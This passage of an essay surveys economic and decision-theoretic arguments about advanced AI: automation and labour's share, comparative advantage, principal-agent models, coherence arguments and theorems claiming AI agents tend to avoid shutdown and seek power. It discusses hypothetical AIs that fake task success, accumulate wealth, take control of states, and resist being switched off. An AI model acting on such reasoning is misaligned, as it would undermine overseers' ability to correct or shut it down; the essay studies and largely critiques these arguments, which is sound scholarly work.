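The argument about inequality is less trivial, because it needs more than full automation. If everybody saved the same share of their income, earned the same return and paid the same rate of tax, inequality would settle at a very high level. It keeps growing only if the rich save a larger share of their income or earn higher returns. Suppose one family has £10 million and another has £1 million, and both earn 10 percent a year. The first family reinvests everything and the second reinvests half. After 50 years the first has about £1.2 billion and the second about £11 million, so the first is about a hundred times as rich as the second, up from ten times. Somebody could accept full automation and still doubt that the rich will go on saving more, or expect governments to tax them.

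Trammell later questioned the premise himself. In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), which the research organisation Forethought published, he points out that labour's share falls towards zero in every standard model of automation, if automation goes far enough. But some people want a human performer at a concert, even if a robot could play just as well. He supposes that a person's utility is

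10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is now the amount of machine-made goods she consumes and L the amount of goods that only people can provide. This is a mild taste for human work, since machines can give her up to 10 units of utility and people at most 1. If L stays at 1, labour's share of her spending is about 9 percent when K is 1, 52 percent when K is 5 and 99 percent when K is 10. She has so many machine-made goods by then that she would pay almost nothing for more of them, while concerts are as scarce as ever.

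Trammell still expects labour's share to fall, because people keep inventing new things to want. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that singers would eventually earn all the income, once everybody had enough horses, cheese and yurts. But later inventions, such as cars and smartphones, gave people other things to buy. Audiences could also spend the time they now spend at concerts on better entertainment from machines. These are reasonable guesses about what people will want, but full automation does not imply them. The outcome therefore depends on an assumption about demand that most models of automation leave out.

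### Comparative advantage

Some economists expect people to keep finding work even if machines are better at everything, because of comparative advantage. Samuelson chose this theory of Ricardo's as his example of a true and non-trivial proposition.

Suppose an AI can make 100 units of good A or 50 units of good B in an hour, and a person can make 1 unit of either. To make one B, the AI has to give up 2 A, but the person gives up only 1. Like the two countries that traded loaves for shirts, both gain if they trade at, say, 1.5 A for each B, although the AI is at least 50 times as fast at making either good. But the person can never get more than 2 A for her hour, because at a higher price the AI would spend 72 seconds making its own B.

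Now suppose anybody can buy unlimited AI time for $1 an hour. An hour of AI time produces 50 B, so nobody will pay more than 2 cents for one B, and the person's hour is worth 2 cents. She would earn only 1 cent by making A, so she is still right to specialise in B.

The usual argument is that even a superior AI is better used making A than B. This holds as long as AI time is scarce. If an hour of it costs $5,000, for example, the person's hour is worth $100. But if another copy of the AI costs only $1 an hour, it can make B without anyone giving up any A. An economist who assumes both that comparative advantage will protect wages and that firms can copy AI workers cheaply has to accept that the protected wage may be tiny. Restrepo (2025) reaches a similar result in a more detailed model of growth with AGI, in which wages approach the value of the computing resources needed to reproduce the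 work.

The wage is only 2 cents an hour, but A now costs 1 cent, so the person can buy 2 A with an hour's work, twice what she could make alone. This is why Trammell thinks that, on the most straightforward model, wages would rise after full automation, although he also thinks they could fall to zero.

The problem is with things AI time can't make, such as land. Suppose the person needs to rent a plot to live on and grow food, and a company would pay $5 a day to cover it with solar panels. Eight hours of making B earn her 16 cents, so she can't outbid the company. If she owned two such plots, she could live on one and rent out the other, and her wage would hardly matter.

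Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, makes the related objection that the theorem of comparative advantage assumes everybody's labour goes on existing whether or not they trade. Horses still had a comparative advantage in something after the car was invented, but feeding them wasn't always profitable. He also points out that an AI might gain more by taking people's land or sunlight than by trading with them. The theorem can't rule this out, because it assumes that the parties can only trade or leave each other alone, which already excludes theft.

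### Hiring an agent with its own goals

In economics, a principal is someone who delegates a task to an agent. The agent may have different goals from the principal, who can't see everything the agent does. Users and AI systems seem to fit this description quite well.

Suppose a firm hires a worker for a job that is worth £100 if it succeeds. The job succeeds 80 percent of the time if the worker makes an effort, and 40 percent if he doesn't. The effort is as bad for him as losing £10. If the firm could watch him, it would pay him £10 to make the effort. Since it sees only whether the job succeeds, it has to offer a bonus for success. A bonus of £25 is just enough, because effort raises his chance of getting it by 40 percentage points, and 0.4 × 25 = 10. His average pay is then 0.8 × 25 = £20, which is £10 more than he needs to make up for the effort. Economists call this extra £10 an agency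 rent. The firm keeps £60 on average, compared with £40 if it pays nothing and he makes no effort.

In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described how a future with AI might go badly. In one part of his account, AI systems become very good at hitting measurable targets, such as profits or the number of complaints to the police, while the things people really care about get worse. In another, some systems come to seek influence for themselves. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this account doesn't fit what economists know about agents. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, yet agency rents are modest. He doubts, for example, that a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs advisers would be worse off with more capable ones. He thinks anyone who believes AI is radically different has the burden of arguing for that view.

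In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined Hanson's reply. They asked Christiano whether his account implied very large agency rents. He said it didn't, because ordinary rents could gradually make AI systems rich, and people might suffer later if they came into conflict with those systems. A model of agency rents covers what the agent earns on the job but not what it does with the money afterwards.

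Carlier and Davidson also considered the fear that an AI will achieve its goal in a disastrous way that nobody had thought of. In almost all principal-agent models, the principal knows every action the agent could take, so Carlier and Davidson object that these models "assume, rather than show" that this danger doesn't exist.

Adding an action to the example shows this. Suppose the worker finds a way to fake success that costs him nothing and always works, but does £1,000 of damage to the firm. He gets £25 by faking it and an average of only £10, after the cost of his effort, by working honestly. So he fakes it, and the firm loses £1,025. We chose the £1,000 ourselves and could as easily have chosen £1 million. The economist Daniel Garrett told Carlier and Davidson that the conclusion follows immediately from such an assumption, which may be why economists have paid it little attention. The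 model with the extra action is therefore no better evidence of a disaster than the original is of safety.

Smaller changes matter too. Suppose the firm can fine the worker £10 for failure and pay him £15 for success. He still gains £25 by succeeding, so he makes the effort, but his average pay falls to £10 and his rent disappears. Carlier and Davidson call such models "brittle" and doubt that there is a general answer to how large AI agents' rents would be.

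Hanson answered in the comments that people can make this kind of complaint about any theory in any field, since every theory has assumptions that might be false. He added that human principals are often unaware of what their agents could do, and that if this mattered a great deal, economists could write useful models of it, even ones as simple as supply and demand. Carlier and Davidson replied that a sudden, very large gap in intelligence would make this unawareness a much bigger problem than it is among people. They conceded that such a large departure from past experience counts somewhat against the scenario.

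They identified a particular assumption, and the result reverses when we drop it. Hanson would be right if they had said only that models have assumptions. His point about perfectly rational agents is also weaker than it looks, because the principals in these models are usually just as rational. After an extensive search, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. The example of the child ruler can support either side. In 1483 the Duke of Gloucester became Protector to the twelve-year-old Edward V, and within three months he had taken the throne as Richard III. Most child rulers have not lost their thrones like this, but the outcome depends on whether anybody can restrain the protector. Most principal-agent models assume that kind of restraint, because they assume that courts will enforce the contract.

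The framework can still be useful. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that it suits groups of language models that delegate work to each other, and that economists already have terms for some of the deception that AI researchers have recently begun to name. This claim is about how to organise the subject, like Friedman's filing system, and doesn't depend on agency rents being small.

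### Does the choice of assumptions do all the work?

In a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit praised the economics but said he had almost no trust in the conclusions as a forecast. He thought Trammell and Patel had overlooked three possibilities. AI systems might come to own most capital, because they would understand new kinds of investment better than people do. People might lose control of the state once it no longer needed them as officials and soldiers. And AI might change what people want, whereas economists usually take preferences as given.

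In 2026 critics extended this complaint to most economic writing about a world with AGI. They say the mathematics is usually correct and fairly easy, but it is hard to choose what to keep when reducing a very complicated world to a few variables and equations. There are so many possible models that an economist with different hunches could have found one with a different conclusion. Some assumptions are so familiar that nobody states them, such as that only people consume goods, that the law protects property, or that we can count the competitors in a market. The last is not obvious if AI systems can copy themselves and merge. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, also complains that key assumptions in these debates often go unstated and are sometimes absurd.

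The four models mostly support the critics, because labour's share can be 1 percent or 99 percent, and a person's hour can be worth 2 cents or $100, depending on the assumptions and without any mistake in the algebra. But the algebra is more informative than the critics allow. Few people would guess that a mild taste for concerts could give labour almost all of the income, or that someone who earns 2 cents an hour might be able to buy more than before.

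The critics also calculate how quickly doubts accumulate. Suppose a forecast depends on ten assumptions, each with a 60 percent chance of being true. If they are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.6^10, or about 0.6 percent. This is probably too low, because assumptions are often correlated. If all ten depended on whether governments and courts keep working, the chance could be as high as 60 percent. A conclusion may also hold even if one of its assumptions is false, which is what economists look for in a robustness analysis.

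Defenders of the models say that forecasts of very fast growth or a falling labour share would still hold if AI systems bought goods for themselves or changed people's preferences. They think Trammell and Patel should have said that they were assuming well-behaved AI and stable institutions, but didn't need to list every other assumption.

This is right about labour's share. In the model where output is AK + BL, labour gets 1 percent of income when AK/BL is 99, whoever owns the machines. But people's total share of income depends greatly on ownership. People get all the income if they own all the machines, but only 50.5 percent if AI systems own half of them.

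This could happen even if AI systems did as they were told. Suppose a rich man leaves his fortune to a foundation that AI systems run, with instructions to advance science and reinvest the profits. They do as he asked, and the foundation grows for centuries without paying anybody an income. If most of the rich did the same, Trammell and Patel would still be right about labour's share, but the heirs of today's rich would not own almost everything.

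## Must a capable AI behave like an expected utility maximiser?

Economists who model an AI system as a worker with its own goals usually assume that it maximises expected utility. Some AI theorists think they can argue for this assumption without knowing what the system's goals are or how its developers built it. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made an argument of this kind in 2007 and 2008, and Yudkowsky later developed it. In outline:

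1. If an agent does not behave as if it maximised expected utility, somebody could offer it a series of trades that it would accept and that would be certain to leave it worse off.
2. A sufficiently capable AI will not accept such a series of trades.
3. Therefore, a sufficiently capable AI will behave as if it maximised expected utility.

People call this a coherence argument. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales points out that using the argument's conclusion requires a further premise, that the conclusion would help us predict what the AI will do. He rejects all three premises but thinks that weaker versions of the argument may survive.

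### Paying to go round in a circle

Suppose a trading program prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will always pay £1 to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A, and a trader offers it three swaps.

| Swap | Gives up | Receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | £1 |
| 2 | C | B | £2 |
| 3 | B | A | £3 |

The program has A again and is £3 poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump. An agent can lose this way even if nobody is trying to cheat it. In one of Omohundro's examples, someone prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley and San Francisco to San Jose, and so wastes a lot of time taking taxis between them.

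Inconsistent choices can be wasteful without being circular. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky describes Robert, a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as he can with a fixed budget. A liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one child, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three people. If Robert pays for the transplant and turns down ten dialysis machines, he saves one life with money that could have saved 30. To avoid this, he has to act roughly as if a life had a single price, whether or not he has one in mind, and pay for whatever saves lives for less than that.

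Yudkowsky's example involving chance comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90 percent chance of $5 million, but most also prefer a 45 percent chance of $5 million to a 50 percent chance of $1 million. No utility function fits both choices. If getting nothing has utility 0, the first choice implies that u($1 million) is greater than 0.9 × u($5 million). The second implies that 0.5 × u($1 million) is less than 0.45 × u($5 million). Doubling both sides gives u($1 million) less than 0.9 × u($5 million), which contradicts the first.

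To show how these preferences can lose you money, Yudkowsky imagines a coin and a switch. If the coin lands heads, you get nothing. If it lands tails, you get $1 million if the switch is at A, or a 90 percent chance of $5 million if it is at B. The switch starts at A. Before the toss, you prefer B's 45 percent chance of $5 million to A's 50 percent chance of $1 million, so you pay a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, you now prefer the certain $1 million, so you pay another penny to move it back. You end up one penny poorer after heads, or two after tails, than if you had left the switch alone.

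In both examples, the agent loses because it evaluates each offer without considering the next. If the trading program knew about all three swaps, it would predict that accepting B would lead it to accept A and end up £3 down. It would stop after the first swap, having paid £1 for C, which it prefers to A. Similarly, you wouldn't pay to move the switch if you knew you would pay to move it back. A convincing money pump therefore has to work on an agent that knows every offer in advance. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends arguments of this kind in his book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022).

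### The theorem and its four conditions

Gustafsson argues for each of the four conditions in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. An agent maximises expected utility if and only if it meets all four.

| Condition | What it requires | What can happen to an agent that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent | It may swap something for a worse version of the same thing |
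| Transitivity | If it likes A at least as well as B, and B at least as well as C, it likes A at least as well as C | It may pay to go round in a circle |
| Independence | If it prefers A to B, it prefers an even chance of A or C to an even chance of B or C | It may pay to move a switch and then pay to move it back |
| Continuity | If it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for A with a small enough risk of C, but not with a large enough one | It may pay a fixed price to avoid a risk, however tiny |

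The theorem does not mention trades or losses. Elliott Thornley made this point in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), and complained that AI researchers had for years cited it and several other theorems as proof of the first premise. Only the money-pump arguments connect the four conditions to losses, and they need extra assumptions about how the agent behaves.

Yudkowsky called his examples intuitive arguments, not proofs. He thought the real proof was the complete class theorem, by the statistician Abraham Wald. The theorem concerns policies, which are rules for what to do given what you observe. If no other policy does at least as well as yours in every circumstance and better in at least one, then your policy maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities. Thornley replies that Wald's theorem assumes the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it can't show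 that a capable agent must have them.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah responded to Thornley by objecting that every theorem has assumptions. He offered a short proof that if an agent can put a price on every swap, and nobody can pump money from it, then its preferences aren't cyclic. Thornley answered that ruling out cyclic preferences doesn't establish expected utility maximisation. They came to agree on the mathematics and disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had made a mistake. Shah thought it unreasonable to expect a plain-English summary of a theorem to list every assumption. His point is fair in general, but a capable AI might well fail to meet the completeness assumption.

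### Refusing any risk

Continuity is the condition for which the money-pump argument is weakest. Suppose an AI will pay a penny to avoid any risk of some disaster, however small the risk. An expected utility maximiser would stop paying once the risk was small enough. For example, if it thought the disaster a million times as bad as losing a penny, it would not pay to avoid a risk of less than one in a million.

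The AI that never stops paying does not suffer a sure loss, because each penny buys a lower risk of disaster. Bales calls this AI "quasi-exploitable", and concludes that nobody has shown the first premise to be true. He also doubts that a capable AI would avoid such preferences. An AI designed to reduce suffering in proportion to the number who suffer might treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. A swindler might then offer to prevent infinite suffering for £100, but the AI would have to consider that he might be lying, and that spending the £100 elsewhere could do more to prevent infinite suffering.

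We could drop continuity, since mathematicians have models of agents that do without it, but these models rule out less behaviour. Bales takes more seriously the option of keeping continuity only to simplify the model. It would then be what Kuorikoski and colleagues call a tractability assumption, and we would want to check whether our predictions about the AI depended on it.

### Agents that cannot compare everything

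Thornley's main target is completeness. Suppose Anna has to choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, as she might be between two envelopes that each contained £10, adding £1 to the egg would make her prefer it. But she may still have no preference between the album and the egg with £1. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and completeness rules it out.

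The money pump that is supposed to be a problem for Anna starts with her holding the egg and £1. She has no preference between these and the album, so she may swap them for it. She also has no preference between the album and the egg alone, so she may then swap the album for the egg. She would then have the egg without the £1, which is worse than what she started with.

Her preferences don't force her to accept both swaps, though. Thornley suggests she can protect herself by never choosing anything she likes less than something she has already turned down. She turned down the egg with £1, so she won't accept the egg alone, and she keeps the album.

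This policy never makes Anna act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows the offers in advance, and she can predict her own later choices. Suppose the policy forbids an option F because she earlier turned down something better, X. This would go against her preferences only if she preferred F to some option P that the policy allows. But if she prefers X to F and F to P, then she prefers X to P, so the policy forbids P too. The policy could also forbid every remaining option, but Anna would foresee this and keep X.

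If this works, Gustafsson's arguments for the other three conditions might not apply to an AI with preferential gaps either. As Thornley notes, those arguments assume that the agent's preferences are complete.

A defender of money pumps could object that the policy is odd, because the egg with £1 is no longer on offer and so shouldn't affect what Anna does now. This objection is reasonable if we are asking whether Anna is rational, as Gustafsson is. It has less force if we are predicting how an AI will behave, because developers could build a system that follows the policy, and the system would lose nothing by its own preferences.

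Bales nonetheless suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds if we only want to model an AI's behaviour, but leaves the matter open. One reason to agree is that the policy can make Anna's gaps hard to see. Suppose she has a similar gap between theatre and football tickets. On Monday she takes a theatre ticket when she could have had a football ticket and £1. On Tuesday she can have either a football ticket alone or a theatre ticket and £1. If she takes the football ticket, she ends up with one of each, whereas the opposite choices would have given her the same tickets and £2. The policy prevents this because, having turned down a football ticket and £1, she can't accept a football ticket alone. Her choices then fit a utility function that ranks theatre above football. As she turns down more options, she may behave more like someone who can compare everything.

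### Would a capable AI avoid sure losses?

The case for the second premise is that developers work hard to make AI systems capable. They keep the systems that perform well, abandon the rest, and increasingly use AI to improve AI. Levine adds that competition may select against agents that pay for a series of trades that leaves them where they started. Bales agrees that this pressure will probably make AI systems less exploitable, but doubts that it will remove every inconsistency.

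He points out that many successful organisations are exploitable. Suppose a company has three directors ranking three plans. Alice ranks them Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. X beats Y by two votes to one, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, so the board's preferences form a cycle even though each director's are consistent. Many companies decide by majority vote despite fierce competition, so such cycles presumably do them little harm. A board can also refuse to reopen a decision, which works much like Thornley's policy.

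Bales also mentions research suggesting that people violate the conditions in ways that many other animals do not. An intelligent agent notices more differences between its options, which may give its preferences more ways to conflict. So making a system more intelligent might make it less consistent.

Inconsistent preferences harm an AI only if it meets offers that exploit them. A swindler would have to know about the inconsistency and be able to supply the goods. The swindler would also have easier methods, such as lying, making threats or using better knowledge of the stock market, and these can work even on an agent with perfectly consistent preferences. Developers might therefore do better to teach a trading program about finance than to remove its last few inconsistencies.

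Bales gives the example of an AI that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing its own successor. If it gave the successor consistent preferences, with A ranked above C, the successor would pay to get A instead of C. But the first AI prefers C to A, so from its point of view the successor would be paying to make things worse. An AI with inconsistent preferences may therefore have a reason not to build a successor with consistent ones.

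These arguments work better against the claim that capable AI systems will be completely immune to exploitation than against a weaker claim. Bales thinks it plausible that AI systems will be pushed towards maximising expected utility, most strongly in situations they often meet and where people could exploit them. For example, if a trading program lost £3 every minute, its owners would notice and fix it, but they might never find out if it lost £3 only when somebody offered it three rare minerals in a particular order.

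### The cost of computing

A program that can take any of 10 actions at each step and plans 20 steps ahead has 10^20 possible sequences of actions to compare. At a billion a second, this would take more than 3,000 years, even if the program could predict exactly what each sequence would lead to. Levine sees this as the drawback of the classical picture, which also assumes that the agent updates its beliefs perfectly after every observation.

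Requiring the AI only to behave as if it had done these calculations may not solve the problem. Bales cites researchers who argue that if an agent's choices always matched the right answer, it must have found the answer somehow, which the AI can't do.

Bales thinks giving up on expected utility for this reason would be an overreaction. An agent can simplify its problem, as travellers do when they plan a journey city by city rather than footstep by footstep. If the program grouped its actions into 3 options at each of 5 stages, it would have only 243 plans to compare. The best of these might not be the best possible plan, but the program's behaviour could still be close to that of an expected utility maximiser.

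Yudkowsky had already accepted in 2017 that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation, but he argued that if a machine is much more intelligent than we are, we may be unable to find its remaining mistakes, so it would look consistent to us. A beginner playing a strong chess program is in this position. He can't find the program's mistakes or predict its next move, but he can predict that it will win. That prediction depends on knowing that the program is trying to win.

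Levine describes an alternative from neuroscience, in which the agent is a predictor. Its goal assigns a probability to each thing it might observe, and it acts to observe the things that the goal makes probable. Surprise is measured by the negative logarithm of the probability, like the penalty in training a language model. Suppose an animal's goal gives warmth a probability of 0.9 and cold 0.1. Warmth then has a surprise of about 0.1 and cold about 2.3. If the animal is equally likely to be warm or cold in the open, its expected surprise there is 1.2. A shelter that cuts the chance of cold to 5 percent lowers the expected surprise to 0.2, so the animal goes to the shelter.

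So far this is expected utility theory in another form, since an agent with a utility of −0.1 for warmth and −2.3 for cold would make the same choice. But the predictor also values information for its own sake, whereas a standard utility maximiser values it only as a means to better decisions. The predictor may look round a corner even if nothing it could see there would change what it does next. It also limits itself to simple beliefs that it can update easily. An agent like this can operate with much less computation, and an outsider who assumed that it maximised expected utility would sometimes predict its behaviour wrongly.

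### Would we learn anything from the conclusion?

If the argument worked and every capable AI behaved as if it maximised expected utility, we still couldn't predict much, because any behaviour fits some utility function over whole histories. Even the trading program that lost £3 counts as maximising utility if it valued C most at the first moment, B at the second and A at the third.

Shah used this point against the coherence argument in "Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior" (2018). A robot that just twitches on the floor maximises some utility function, so maximising one doesn't show that a system has goals in the ordinary sense, let alone that it is dangerous.

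As in consumer theory, the first premise has content only if we limit what utility can depend on. But if utility can depend only on what the agent ends up with, an agent that cares about something else can violate the conditions without losing anything it values. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home ends up where she started with less money, but the airline has not exploited her.

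Ronny Fernandez, in his *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts that Shah's argument is sound but thinks it misses a connection between coherence and goals. Katja Grace (2021) describes such a connection in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She thinks what matters is whether pressure towards consistency makes some kinds of behaviour more likely, even if it makes none impossible.

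She also distinguishes behaviour that can be interpreted as consistent from an agent that is consistent. Suppose an AI assistant agrees to buy you a gym membership for $5 a week. It then switches to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and later saves $1 by giving up the right to go in the mornings. You now pay $6 for something no better than the $5 membership. An observer could invent a utility function for which this sequence is optimal. But if the assistant in fact wants you to have a good membership and to keep your money, it has a reason to change how it weighs the two.

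Grace thinks the pressure could act through the agent correcting itself, its makers correcting it, or more consistent rivals doing better. She expects the result to look like the original agent with fewer conflicts. For example, if an agent will sometimes trade 15 blue balls for a red one and sometimes refuses to trade more than 10, it is more likely to settle on a rate of about 12 than to come to value some exact sequence of trades. It would then waste less and get more of what it wanted, so it would seem more goal-directed.

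Grace's argument answers Shah if he meant that we can learn nothing from coherence about what AI systems will probably do. But it is a guess about how agents change, and Grace admits that nobody knows how strong the pressure is. After hundreds of thousands of years, people still make the inconsistent choices Allais described. Her argument also applies most directly to systems that already have something like preferences, and whether a given AI system has them is a question for experiment.

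Some AI theorists go further than Grace and claim that any system able to act on the world as people do must be close to a utility maximiser. On this view, evidence that today's systems are not like that shows only that they aren't yet capable enough. The claim risks becoming empty, because its defenders could dismiss every counterexample in the same way. To avoid this, they would have to name a level of capability that we can measure without checking for consistency. One possible measure is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a system completes about half the time. Levine reports that this had reached about sixteen hours for software tasks by May 2026.

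The claim also covers people, so their behaviour is a test of it. The shoppers and savers in the experiments on GARP were much more consistent than random choosers, but most were not perfectly consistent. This fits the claim if "close to" is read loosely enough. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* argues that an intelligent system has no fixed final goal and instead does whatever tended to improve its performance while it was being selected. For example, people like sugar because it helped their ancestors survive, and they still like it when it harms them. But a taste for sugar can be perfectly consistent, so this argument is a better objection to the idea that an AI will pursue the goal it was selected for than to the idea that its preferences will be consistent.

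Bales concludes that we need to know what kind of utility function an AI is likely to have. We might study how developers train today's systems, or argue that simple utility functions are more likely than complicated ones because they are easier to compute. We would also need to know something about the AI's beliefs, since strange enough beliefs can make almost any action look sensible. This knowledge has to come from outside the theorem, and Bales wonders whether it might be more informative than the theorem itself. If we knew only that an AI maximised expected utility, we could not even predict that it would play chess. If we also knew that it valued every game of chess it won, wherever and whenever, we could predict that it would not choose to stop after ten wins if it could easily play on.

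## Does it follow from having goals that an AI will seek power?

Some AI theorists think that even if we don't know what an AI wants, we can predict that it will try to stay switched on and gather resources, because these help with almost any goal. Steve Omohundro argued for this in 2008. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea under the name of instrumental convergence, the claim that some means serve a wide range of final goals, which are the things an agent wants for their own sake.

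*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) collects the standard examples. A destroyed robot can't fetch the coffee. An AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible will resist any attempt to change that goal, because the change would lead to fewer paperclips. Money, information and computing power would help with both coffee and paperclips. Many later writers group all these means as forms of power.

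### Useful by definition?

In a 2021 report on the dangers of AI, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote that power is "extremely useful to accomplishing objectives", "almost by definition". That sounds like the kind of result Schumpeter complained about. If power means the ability to achieve your goals, saying that power helps you achieve them only restates the definition. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow made this objection in 2024. In a passage that Tarsney quotes, he grants that such a definition makes the claim easy to establish, but thinks the claim is then uninteresting for the same reason.

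The claim has more content if we define power without mentioning success. Suppose power consists of money, computer hardware and being switched on. Power could then turn out to be useless for many goals. A person who wants a quiet life, for example, might find a large fortune a nuisance.

Even if power is useful for most goals, it doesn't follow that anyone will seek it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

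- Usefulness: some things, such as money, would help with a wide range of goals.
- Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue these things.
- Catastrophic pursuit: they are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power over its future.

Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence moves from the claim that something would be useful to many agents to the claim that many agents are likely to pursue it. Thorstad objects that he has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow, even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) likewise argues that we need further strong premises to conclude that an AI will dangerously resist being switched off just because survival is useful to it.

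Carlsmith's remark supports only the claim about usefulness. The claims about pursuit are predictions, and an AI that never gathered more resources than its task required would be evidence against them. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) treats instrumental convergence as a conditional claim that researchers have to test.

### Counting outcomes

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to get from the usefulness of power to power-seeking behaviour by proving a theorem. Suppose, for example, that an AI can let its operators switch it off, or it can stay on and become a translator, a chess coach or a weather forecaster. We don't know what the AI wants, so we draw a utility for each of the four outcomes at random. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest utility, and three of the four require staying on, so staying on is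 best with a probability of 3/4.

The range of the utilities doesn't matter. Any four different numbers, such as 10, 6, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. The highest number goes to being off in 6 of these and to one of the jobs in the other 18.

Turner and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for agents that move from state to state and collect a reward in each. Suppose the agent cares only about its average reward over an endless future and has more than one place where it could settle permanently. Then, for any set of rewards, at least half of the ways of rearranging them among the states make it best to avoid shutdown. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli raised this to at least three quarters for an environment with one shutdown state and three other states where the agent can stay forever.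 They say that perhaps only one in a million ways of rewarding a player of the video game *Pac-Man* would make it best to die immediately.

This result doesn't depend on the agent having an instinct to survive. The same theorem implies that a robot will tend not to stay forever at one particular spot in the middle of a room, because it could settle in so many other places. Shutdown differs because the robot can't leave it, so to end up anywhere else, the robot has to avoid being shut down at all.

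Turner and colleagues measure an agent's power, roughly, by how well it could do on average across many possible goals. If the utilities in our example are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an AI with one possible outcome gets 1/2 on average. An AI that can pick the best of two gets 2/3, and one that can pick the best of three gets 3/4.

Now suppose we describe the off state in more detail. Before the AI is turned off, its operators let it choose whether they will then store its files in London, Paris or Rome. There are six outcomes, three with the AI on and three with it off, and the probability that staying on is best is only 1/2, although the AI and its possible jobs are the same as before.

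| Ways of being off | Ways of staying on | Probability that staying on is best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 75% |
| 3 | 3 | 50% |
| 9 | 3 | 25% |
| 1 | 99 | 99% |

Thorstad uses the same step against the theorem. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave, and where it does only something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most agents will tend to go there. In that case, we could remove the danger just by teaching AI systems about Dreamland. Anyone who replies that a clever agent would see all these states as much the same has given up on counting outcomes, and so has no reason to treat a single shutdown state as unlikely to be the best.

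The result depends on the symmetry assumption that any outcome is as likely as any other to receive a given utility. The environment determines how many outcomes each option leads to, and the assumption turns these numbers into probabilities. Without it, the probability that staying on is best could take any value in the same environment. For example, if being off is five times as likely as each of the three jobs to be the AI's favourite outcome, that probability is only 3/8.

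A defender could reply that some descriptions are better than others. Hardly any goals depend on whether the files are in London or Paris, but many depend on whether the AI is a translator or a chess coach. This reply is reasonable, but it is a claim about what the AI's goals are likely to be. An AI that cared only about how much electricity it used might see no difference between the three jobs, which would leave it only two outcomes to compare. To count the outcomes properly, we need to know which differences matter to the AI, but we were counting outcomes because we didn't know its goals.

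This objection doesn't undermine the coffee robot's reason for staying on. If we know that the robot wants to fetch coffee, we can see without counting anything that it has to stay on until it has done so. But this reason comes from a particular goal, and it may no longer apply once the coffee has arrived.

### Does training break the symmetry?

Developers don't choose an AI's goals at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards, and that some ways of reshuffling rewards are more likely than others. They add that it may still be hard to find rewards that don't favour seeking power in a bad way.

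Thorstad illustrates the problem with his own values. He gives helping an old lady across the street a value of 1 and robbing her a value of −100. If we swapped the two numbers, he would rob her. If we add blackmail and murder to the list, most ways of reshuffling his values favour some crime. But adding them doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime, because his values weren't drawn at random. He thinks a superintelligent AI could learn enough about morality, even from imperfect training, to prefer being switched off to disempowering humanity. The theorem is not evidence for or against this view, because the agents it describes don't learn their values.

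Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, add training to the model. They assume that training gives an agent a goal that its behaviour during training served as well as possible. Usually more than one goal fits. In their example, researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game, with the coin always at the end of the level. Both "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" fit this training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

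Training therefore limits the agent's rewards only in states it visited during training. Suppose it enters a new situation from which it can't return to any familiar state. It can shut down or go on to any of n new states that it can visit again and again. Training doesn't limit its rewards in any of these states, so we can reshuffle those rewards as before. Krakovna and Kramar prove that the agent avoids shutdown for at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit its training. This is three quarters with three such states, and 99 percent with 99.

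The proof also assumes that rewards are never negative and that the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once. Suppose the agent gets 5 for shutting down and 1 for each visit to some other state. If it can make ten visits without much delay, it gets more by staying on. But if each visit gave it −1 instead, and it had no better state to go to, it would shut down at once.

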